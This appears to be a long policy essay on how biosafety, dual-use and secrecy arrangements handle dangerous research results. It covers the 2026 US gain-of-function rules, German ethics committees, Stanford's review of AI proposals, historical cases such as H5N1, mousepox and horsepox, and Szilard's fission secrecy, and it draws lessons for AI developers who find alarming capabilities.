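Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether the project falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. The institution's Contact for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research then certifies that the application is accurate. If the project might qualify, the investigator must also assess its risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee, and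 it suggests non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive details.

If a funding agency is considering the project, the investigator and the institutional committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to a single federal panel, the independent third-party review body. Its members are to include specialists in fields from microbiology and medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can give it information. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 days for emergencies and national security projects. The agency then decides whether to fund the project.

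The panel may also audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers state that their project is not dangerous. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. According to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's guide, agencies must also write the rules into their awards in a way that exposes institutions to the False Claims Act. That law allows the government to recover several times its losses from anyone who obtains federal money through false statements. It also lets private citizens, including colleagues of the accused, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

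Much of this system was still missing in late 2026. The federal panel was due by October 18 and guidance from the funding agencies by November 17. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. Research that NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the pause will end once the guidance and the review mechanisms are both in place, so at least part of the system was evidently not ready. The policy gives the deadline for guidance as 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. The later deadline is January 16, 2027, when institutions must also have their own committees and contacts.

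Most AI work falls outside these reviews. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country or organization on a US list of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone plans to make the agent in a laboratory. A biologist may therefore need a federal review before making an agent that a model designed, but the developer who discovered that the model could design it does not need one. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI and biology, but it has no stated duty to advise developers.

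### When a funded project goes wrong

Suppose a university team has an NIH grant to study a weakened animal virus that might be useful in a vaccine. The investigator attested that the work was not dangerous, the biosafety committee approved the containment, and the federal panel never saw the project. Eight months later, a routine check suggests that one strain spreads between animals more easily than the original.

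The investigator now has to classify the result, because the U.S. Government policy sets different duties for different degrees of danger.

| What the investigator now thinks | What must happen to the work | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A listed outcome is possible but highly unlikely | It can continue, with the usual monitoring | Nobody, unless biosafety rules require it |
| The project may be potential dangerous research | It should halt while the investigator and the institutional committee analyze the risks and benefits | The funding agency, with no stated deadline |
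| The project may be dangerous research | It must halt immediately | The institutional contact, the institutional committee and the funding agency, all within 24 hours |

If the federal panel had already reviewed the project, the investigator would also have to stop work and notify all three parties of any increase in risk, even one below the most serious category. They would then decide whether to change the safety plan or ask for another review.

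If an investigator thinks a strain may meet the definition of dangerous research, the team stops work, and the university and NIH are notified within a day. The institutional committee can analyze the evidence, but it cannot authorize the work to continue with federal money. If the result meets the definition, NIH cannot authorize it either, because the prohibition has no exception for research that began innocently. A safety plan can change an experiment so that it stays outside the definition, but it cannot create an exception.

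If the evidence is ambiguous, NIH must decide, possibly with a recommendation from the federal panel. The 90-day target applies to projects that an agency is considering for funding, but the policy sets no time limit for deciding on a project that has already stopped. It also gives little guidance on what the team should do with the strain and the data in the meantime. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would endanger national security, and journals may choose to scrutinize a manuscript more closely.

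The hardest judgment comes at the start, when the investigator has the least evidence. Baer points out that distinguishing a "substantial risk" of an outcome from the mere "potential" for it will often take scientific judgment. The investigator can ask the institutional contact, whose job includes helping staff apply the policy. But the contact also certifies the institution's applications and deals with the funding agency, and may feel obliged to report what the investigator describes. The policy does not provide a confidential adviser, who would be most useful in those first few hours.

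### Do penalties make people ask earlier?

Under the policy, a researcher can lose funding for a deliberately false attestation. The same penalty can apply to a researcher who fails to recognize and report a dangerous result that nobody anticipated. Investigators therefore cannot skip a follow-up test and rely on ignorance as a defense, and a university with millions of dollars at stake has good reason to train its staff and answer their questions.

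But asking is also expensive. The work has to stop for an unknown length of time, and the policy contains no explicit promise of leniency for people who come forward promptly. A rough calculation shows how this could affect someone who thought only about their own career. Suppose that reporting costs the laboratory six months of work, that the penalty for silence is five years without funding, and that there is a 25% chance of anyone discovering a dangerous result that the laboratory kept quiet about. If q is the probability that the result really is dangerous, the expected cost of silence is:

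0.25 × q × 60 months = 15q months

The expected penalty for saying nothing exceeds the six months lost by asking only if q, the probability that the strain is dangerous, is above 40%. An investigator who puts q at 20% would do better to say nothing. Doubling the penalty to ten years would lower the threshold to 20%, and cutting the time lost by asking from six months to two weeks would lower it to about 3%.

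These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the loss of the project if the result proves dangerous. The real chance of discovery may be well below 25%, because auditors check what researchers wrote in their proposals and would often miss something that happened eight months later. Still, the comparison suggests that making it easier to ask questions does more for early warning than punishing silence. A government could do both by keeping severe penalties for concealment while letting a researcher discuss a result with an adviser for a day or two before the formal duties begin.

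If researchers cannot tell which work the rules cover, cautious ones may also halt and report harmless work, which would take up the time of the committees that have to assess it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer the government to invest in safe facilities and training.

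The reporting system is still too new for anyone to test any of this against experience, and earlier American reviews left little evidence to learn from. *High Risk Research* (2026), by the US government's audit office (GAO), urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such work. The new federal panel will have to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed, which should help.

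### Germany's advisory committees

Germany responded to the same bird flu controversy by building a system of advice, including a national Joint Committee created in 2015, according to Lengauer (2022) in *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*. Thomas Lengauer has co-chaired the committee, which belongs to the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences.

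Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* says the committee encourages universities and institutes to set up their own ethics committees for security-relevant research, and guides their work. The Joint Committee does not approve research. The local committees, known by the German abbreviation KEF, advise on research whose knowledge, products or technologies someone could misuse to harm people, their freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and would cause considerable damage.

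This definition does not mention pathogens, so a computer scientist or an engineer can use a KEF as readily as a virologist. The committees assess how someone could misuse a specific method or result, and the researcher then decides whether to go ahead. The presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina defend this division of responsibility in their foreword to the Joint Committee's fifth report, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024). A negative opinion from a KEF does not by itself prohibit anything, though the researcher may still have to obey laws such as export controls.

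Of the committees in this section, the KEFs come closest to a consultation channel. Researchers can consult them with little effort, so one would expect the committees to be busy.

KEFs and similar bodies have a light workload. By late 2024, at least 122 of them were advising more than 300 research institutions. The Joint Committee's four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee in eight years. Nine of those cases (7%) ended in a wholly negative opinion. The surveys probably missed some cases, and many committees did not exist for the whole period, but the workload would be light even with several times as many cases.

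Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude from the surveys that research of serious concern is still a rare exception in universities. They may well be right, but the surveys would also find few cases if researchers seldom thought to ask a committee. The report says that many institutions have not made the committees a permanent part of how they work, that researchers do not always know about or accept them, and that expertise is lost when members leave. A committee that sees one case in eight years will also find it hard to get good at its job.

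Some of the cases concerned foreign partners, military funding, data protection or export controls rather than a frightening result. The presidents warn against giving the committees too many new tasks of this kind and want them to concentrate on how specific research could be misused. The Joint Committee has drawn up questions to help researchers decide whether to consult a KEF, and others to guide the committees' assessments. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for the committees, includes model statutes that the Joint Committee revised in December 2025.

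AI is now one of the Joint Committee's main concerns. The fifth report has a section on the misuse of generative AI and warns about combining AI with biometrics, engineering and biotechnology. Its overall figures do not separate AI cases from the rest, so they cannot show how often AI researchers have sought advice or whether a committee had the expertise to help them. The system mainly serves public research. More than 150 institutions, research organizations and scholarly societies had named a contact person for security-relevant research, but only one industry association had, so an engineer at a German AI company would probably have no KEF to ask.

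### Stanford's trial with AI proposals

In 2020, Stanford University began reviewing AI projects for their effects on society. American universities already had ethics boards for research on human subjects, but under federal rules, those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project could therefore pass an ethics review without anyone asking whether the finished system would be dangerous.

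In *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a review process they developed with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which awards research grants. Applicants wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce those risks. The institute first chose proposals on scientific merit, then passed them to a panel of professors from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science. Researchers could not receive the money until they had completed the review.

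The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked for further discussion with all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Its members most often raised harm to minority groups, whom to involve in the research, dual use and the makeup of datasets.

All the researchers who responded to a survey afterwards were willing to go through the review again, and 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the researchers were judging their own work. They also had a reason to be polite about the review, because their grants depended on it. But the result suggests that AI researchers will accept questions about misuse if the discussion is short and usually ends in approval.

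Stanford kept the review after the trial and extended it to grant programs outside AI. The process depends on a university fund that can withhold money, so it would be difficult to copy at a company that pays for its own research. It also takes place before a project starts, so a Stanford researcher whose model did something alarming a year later would know which professors to call but would have no grant application for them to review.

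## What have biosafety and dual-use committees failed to catch?

Stanford's panel may see a project too early to spot a danger. The bird flu papers that led to much of today's American and German oversight were reviewed too late. Nobody examined how someone could misuse the results until the scientists had finished the work and submitted it to two journals.

### Bird flu: a review that came too late

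In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

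The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, read the manuscripts that autumn. It had no complaint about the laboratories' safety precautions. It wanted other scientists to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but feared that the details would help someone recreate the viruses, so in December it advised the journals to leave the details out. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* recounts.

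The board changed its mind three months later. By then the authors had revised their manuscripts and presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, and the board could question them directly and hear a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The majority no longer thought the papers would be immediately useful to an attacker, and expected them to help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker and doubted that it would help surveillance much in the near term. HealthDay (2012) reported that the US health secretary accepted the majority's advice.

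Much of the information that changed the board's mind came from the authors, who could have provided it a year earlier if anyone had asked. NSABB said that reviewers should identify such problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready. It also said that no secure system existed for sharing sensitive details with only the scientists and health officials who needed them. By the end of 2011 the board could try to withhold the methods, but the idea was already public, and the argument over publication drew more attention to it.

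The split vote also shows the risk of relying on one adviser. If Fouchier had privately asked one randomly chosen voting member of the board, he would have had a one-in-three chance of being advised not to publish his results. Asking three members and following the majority would have reduced that chance only to about one in four. The members were well informed and had read the same manuscript, and more consultation might not have brought them to agree.

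### Mousepox: a danger outside the committees' question

Two committees reviewed the mousepox experiment before it began. Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw wanted to modify a virus that infects mice, as a way to control mouse populations in Australia. The biosafety committee at Jackson's employer, the national science agency CSIRO, considered the risks to people and the environment, and a government committee gave final approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* reports that the researchers told the committees the modified virus might suppress the animals' immune systems and kill them. The researchers thought this unlikely because their mice were genetically resistant to mousepox. According to Jackson, neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment.

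The virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, and a similar change to smallpox might defeat the human vaccine. The committees had asked whether this virus could hurt anyone if it escaped, and their answer was probably right. They had no duty to ask what somebody working with a different virus might learn from the experiment.

It is debatable whether the result was a surprise. Jackson himself noted that four earlier papers had reported similar effects in another virus. Lewis and colleagues describe a second group at the same institution who thought the outcome was predictable and nobody should have attempted the work. A specialist in that literature might have warned Jackson and Ramshaw, or at least persuaded them to decide in advance what they would do if the virus proved lethal.

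The researchers consulted quite widely once they had the result. They spoke to Australian colleagues and two leading authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, which did not object because the work broke no rule of the international treaty against biological weapons. According to *Killer virus*, a news report from the time, the researchers also consulted the Department of Defence before submitting the paper. They published in February 2001. "We wanted to warn the general population," Jackson said. Physiology News later asked Alistair Ramsay, another member of the team, whether publishing would still have been right had they made the discovery after the anthrax attacks in the United States that autumn. He thought it would.

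This was close to a consultation channel, though the team had to set it up themselves. They could consult people who understood smallpox, and the decision remained theirs. The government's answer was probably the weakest part, because complying with a weapons treaty is little evidence that a paper wouldn't help an attacker. However, Lewis and colleagues report that officials also worried that another team, if not warned, might make the same mistake with a contagious virus. Critics still think the paper should never have been published. Others credit it with encouraging work on drugs by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox.

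### Horsepox: approvals that settled little

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta consulted more official bodies than Jackson and Ramshaw had, and drew more criticism. With money from the drug company Tonix, they used manufactured DNA to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. They hoped it could become a safer smallpox vaccine. Someone could use the same general method to make smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

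Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say they obtained every approval their university required, commissioned a legal review and told WHO about their research interests. They also asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate their paper on synthesizing horsepox virus. *PLOS ONE* then sent the paper to a committee of editors and outside experts on dual-use research, who agreed unanimously that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The journal published it in January 2018.

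Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, doubts that these reviews matched the risk. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), he points out that Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, yet did not seek its approval or tell it about the work until he had finished. Evans himself thought the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of what he proposed. Inglesby saw the main danger in the published method, which could affect people anywhere.

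The journal's committee considered the method and decided that it added nothing specific to what an expert could already learn from work on other viruses. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) calls this misleading, because the paper explained how the team had solved several problems that nobody had solved before for this family of viruses. It also notes that other journals had rejected the paper, at least partly for security reasons. Inglesby points out that authors need only one willing journal, which is the unilateralist's curse again, with editors instead of researchers. Noyce and Evans reply that capable scientists do not need a blueprint, that the work still takes rare skill, and that governments should control possession of dangerous viruses because they cannot hold back the technology.

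Outsiders can't easily settle this because neither the university nor the journal published its deliberations. Earlier advice does seem like it would have been useful, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already had a horsepox sample and later said it would have shared it. The team might therefore have studied a vaccine without making the virus. But that might not have satisfied Tonix, because Noyce and Evans say synthesis also gave them "commercial freedom to operate."

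Experts do not agree on whether the rules covered the experiment. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told ContagionLive that Canada's rules should have covered it. According to a case study from Pandora Report (2024), the US biosecurity policies then in force would not have applied if followed exactly as written, though ordinary biosafety review probably would have. Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, told Scientific American (*Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*) that an American team would have faced more reviews, but he did not know whether those reviews would have stopped the work.

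### Committees that nobody told, and committees that did not meet

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught a *Brucella* infection while cleaning laboratory equipment. *Brucella* is on the US list of potential biological weapons, so the university had to tell the CDC at once. It waited until April 2007, about a year after doctors had confirmed the illness, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Meanwhile, three more workers were exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university did not report that either. University officials said they had thought the duty applied only to confirmed illnesses.

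The public learned of all this because the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, asked for the university's records. The CDC suspended the work in June 2007 and sent 18 investigators. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reports that they found experiments the agency had never approved, at least seven cases of unapproved people having access to dangerous organisms, and three missing vials. The university paid a fine of $1 million, then the largest of its kind. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, doubted the fine would deter anyone and thought bad publicity was the heavier penalty.

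Hammond had begun looking into the committees in 2004, when he faxed 390 of them to ask for their meeting minutes. Many universities declined, and others struggled to show that they had a working committee. Hammond told Undark (*The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, 2022) that Utah State University, a centre for research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

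The published totals vary, apparently because Hammond reported on different groups of institutions. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* says that fewer than 5% of 439 committees at universities, institutes and companies offered adequate public access. An article that GMWatch (2005) reposted refers to 218 college and university committees. In that article, NIH and the committees reply that many universities had simply misunderstood loosely written guidelines. NIH sent the committees a memo on minutes and public access in May 2004.

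Hammond's survey measured openness, and a committee that is bad at answering letters may still review experiments well. Undark repeated the exercise on a small scale in late 2021 by contacting eight institutions in the New York area. After six weeks none had supplied minutes, and one never replied. But four eventually let a reporter attend, and the three meetings Undark observed included brisk, detailed discussion. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory could keep two coronaviruses from mingling.

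Stronger evidence comes from surveys that other researchers sent to hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, which Undark also describes. Many committees did not train their members, and many approved work without involving the full committee, both of which violated NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments reached the committee. The results cover only institutions that chose to answer, and those that didn't were probably no better.

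NIH can act when it learns of a problem. After finding that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly, it made the committee re-examine all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, said researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping." He found that a committed chair with the university's support could change this, though he had to criticise senior colleagues' work while seeking tenure. But NIH mostly waits for problems to reach it. In an old reminder, it told institutions that compliance was mandatory and promised a year of site visits. Yet NIH official Jessica Tucker told Undark in 2022 that the agency does not audit committees because that is not a funder's role.

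### Boston University: whose approval was needed?

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus. They wanted to know why the Omicron variant caused milder disease, so they had given an early strain of the virus Omicron's spike, a protein on the virus's surface. The hybrid killed eight of ten infected mice, while Omicron killed none. Newspapers reported that the university had built a deadlier virus, although the unmodified early strain had killed all six mice that received it.

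The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, but the university had not raised it with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds such research. At the time, work that might make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous needed an extra federal review only if the federal health department paid for it. The university said it had used its own money and that the hybrid virus was not more dangerous than the original.

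The paper, however, acknowledged five NIH grants. NIH (2022) wrote to ask about them, and Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that three of the citations were mistakes. The other two grants had paid for shared equipment. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, said that "it is a murky world" but that the university had no duty to report the work.

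Luis Martinez-Sobrido and Chengjin Ye of the Texas Biomedical Research Institute apparently had less trouble with the same problem. They wanted to do nearly identical experiments, already had a NIAID grant, and asked the agency first. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that NIAID and their biosafety committee agreed, on the clear condition that they stop and tell NIAID if the virus became significantly more dangerous.

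The Boston experiment may not have been dangerous. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, considered it relatively low-risk, since newer variants had already displaced both parent strains. But the rule for deciding who should review it was flawed because it depended on the source of funding, which has nothing to do with the danger. NIH's 2026 draft would remove the funding distinction for biosafety review at institutions it funds.

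### How much does dual-use review find?

The federal review that Boston University avoided was rarely used. NSABB's *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), a draft by two of the board's working groups, found that funding agencies had referred only three projects for this review since it began in 2017. The reviewers approved two with changes and part of the third. The agency eventually moved all of the third project's money to safer approaches.

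A separate policy covered dual-use research of concern, the official term for biology that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. It applied to 15 listed organisms and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The working groups concluded that the policy seemed to have worked as intended, but only for "a small fraction" of life sciences research. They based the favourable part of this conclusion on accounts from scientists, administrators and officials, who could not have described cases they had failed to notice.

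No good national count of such projects seems to exist. Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of little transparency about what dual-use pathogen research was going on or who was doing it. The German surveys are better in this respect, though they too found few cases.

Three referrals could mean that only three projects in the whole country deserved a second look and the agencies found them all. They could equally mean that 30 did and the agencies found a tenth, or that 300 did and they found one in a hundred. The number of referrals depends on how many dangerous projects exist, what share of them reviewers recognise, and how many false alarms they raise, so it is not enough to work out either the total or the share.

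There is good reason to suspect that dual-use research often goes unrecognised. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, argue that the label has never clearly identified the research that needs extra scrutiny. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, recorded two days of discussion among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists in October 2024. The participants were reading a new federal policy that the government withdrew before it took effect. One said that the people in charge of applying it "literally don't know how to apply this," and others expected two institutions to interpret the same rule in opposite ways. The organisers had invited people through professional networks, and a new policy always causes some confusion, so the discussions cannot show how often reviewers get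 a real case wrong. But the participants were specialists, and most bench scientists would presumably find the text no easier.

The specialists often have nobody to ask either. Gillum and Vogel describe biosafety work as frequently "a solo mission," in which an officer with an unfamiliar dual-use question has to find someone at another institution and hope they will share their experience. A consultation channel would help reviewers as well as researchers.

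Some scientists also withhold their work. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that his team had grown the coronavirus alongside antibody drugs and identified mutations that later appeared in Omicron's descendants. NIAID had not paid for those experiments, but it supported related work in his laboratory, and he worried about how its officials would see them. He scaled the research back and did not publish. "There's a lot of valuable information that could have been shared," he said. His decision may have deprived other scientists of an early warning. No committee had ruled against him, so a count of reviews would not include a case like this.

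### Mirror life: a hazard that scientists caught themselves

Most of the molecules that make up living things can take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. Some synthetic biologists hoped to build a bacterium from the opposite forms, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and in 2024 the scientists closest to the subject thought it was at least a decade away.

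Some of these biologists discussed the idea privately with immunologists, ecologists and security specialists before saying anything in public. The group came to fear that the immune defences of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that few natural predators could eat it. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," with a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to work on individual mirror molecules. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work.

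The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the risks of mirror life in June 2025. Gillum and colleagues mention that the US National Academies were reviewing the subject by that December.

An ordinary biosafety committee would probably have missed the danger of mirror cells, because it reviews one laboratory's next experiment and each early step towards a mirror cell is harmless. The danger became clear only when people from several fields considered where the steps were leading, and few committees include an immunologist, a plant scientist and an ecologist. Adamala and the others gave up work they cared about even though no rule required it, which is some evidence that scientists will act on advice they are free to ignore.

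They had years to talk, no competitor about to finish first, and the freedom to describe the whole idea to outsiders without breaking a contract. An AI developer with an alarming result usually lacks these advantages. It is also easy to give this case too much weight, because people know about it through the famous paper that came out of it. A private consultation that ended in bad advice would probably have stayed private.

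### Harm that never happened

Defenders of the committees can similarly argue that critics collect the failures but rarely see the successes. If a biosafety officer persuades someone to use a weaker virus, nothing happens and no journalist writes about it. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience, because an institution has too much to lose from one. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. If those stories are true, scientists have stopped some dangerous work without leaving any record.

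This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the system by its scandals, but it is not evidence that the system works, since a committee that prevented nothing would leave just as few traces. Better records would help distinguish effective committees from ineffective ones. A University of Wisconsin paper on bird flu, *Highly Pathogenic H5 Influenza Viruses Isolated between 2016 and 2017*, states that a university subcommittee reviewed the manuscript and decided it was not dual-use research of concern. If every paper and project carried such a note, researchers could at least count the reviews that ended in "no." Committees could also record what they asked people to change, as the federal reviewers did for their three projects.

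Records would still leave out whatever the committee failed to recognise. To estimate that, a second group of experts could review the same projects without knowing what the committee had decided. Suppose the committee flags 12 projects, the second group flags 15, and six are on both lists. The committee has then found six of the second group's 15, or 40%. If the two groups work independently and every flagged project really is worrying, its 12 projects are about 40% of the total:

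12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 worrying projects

Together the two groups found 21, so both missed about nine. If they share blind spots, as people with the same training often do, the number they missed is higher. The second group should therefore include people from outside the committee's field.

NSABB reports that some institutions chose to check all their pathogen research for dual-use concerns, not only work on the 15 listed agents. Comparing them with similar institutions that kept to the list would be a cheaper test. If the institutions that checked everything found many more worrying projects, then narrow rules explain much of the low count elsewhere. If they still found almost nothing, the defenders would have a much stronger case. An anonymous survey could cover the remaining gap by asking scientists whether they had ever dropped, hidden or destroyed a result because it worried them, and whether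 they had asked anyone first.

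## What happened when scientists submitted their findings to secret government review?

Committees in biology have rarely kept a finished result out of print, but physicists and cryptographers have worked under arrangements that could prevent publication. In 1940 American physicists let a committee of colleagues hold back papers about uranium, and in the early 1980s cryptographers sent manuscripts to the National Security Agency. Congress has also let officials keep a private person's idea secret without that person's consent.

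### Szilard's appeal for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933, when it occurred to him that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If one neutron could break up a nucleus and free two more, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the methods Szilard then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

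News that neutrons could split uranium reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered remote, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not keeping them secret. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

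They had not yet published the most important number. A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes at least one more, so it matters how many neutrons each fission releases. The Columbia group estimated about two, in which case half of them would have to split another nucleus. With three or four, between a quarter and a third would be enough. (The true figure is about 2.5, or 40%.)

German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi until he agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Weisskopf's friend Halban. They proposed that authors send papers to the journals as usual, so that nobody would lose credit for a discovery, but that the journals wait to print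 them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange the manuscripts.

The plan nearly succeeded. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* helped. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret, or that fission could produce a devastating explosion, but he went along with it.

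Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as he knew, two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group had proposed it. If a rival published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and they had learned of an American press release about neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back that the release concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot answered, "My opinion is to publish now."

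Columbia then published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Joliot, Fermi and Bohr were among the best advisers in the world on whether an atomic bomb was feasible, and all three thought one unlikely or many years away. They were right about the designs that anyone had considered by then, which needed tons of natural uranium. A confidential adviser in 1939 would probably have told Szilard to calm down.

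### How a paper moved through Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, whose careers would suffer if they didn't publish. In April 1940 an admiral observing a committee meeting replied by suggesting that the scientists censor themselves.

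Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design and asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Slowing neutrons helps sustain a chain reaction, and the measurement meant that a reactor could use carbon to slow them without losing too many. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because French and British scientists neglected carbon too.

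In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper and wondered whether to withhold it. Turner had predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying that an official scheme was under way, and persuaded Turner to delay publication. An AI developer might want this kind of consultation today. Szilard's advice was excellent, although he made it sound more official than it was.

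In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published an experiment showing the first step of Turner's process without asking anyone, because they had not connected it with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

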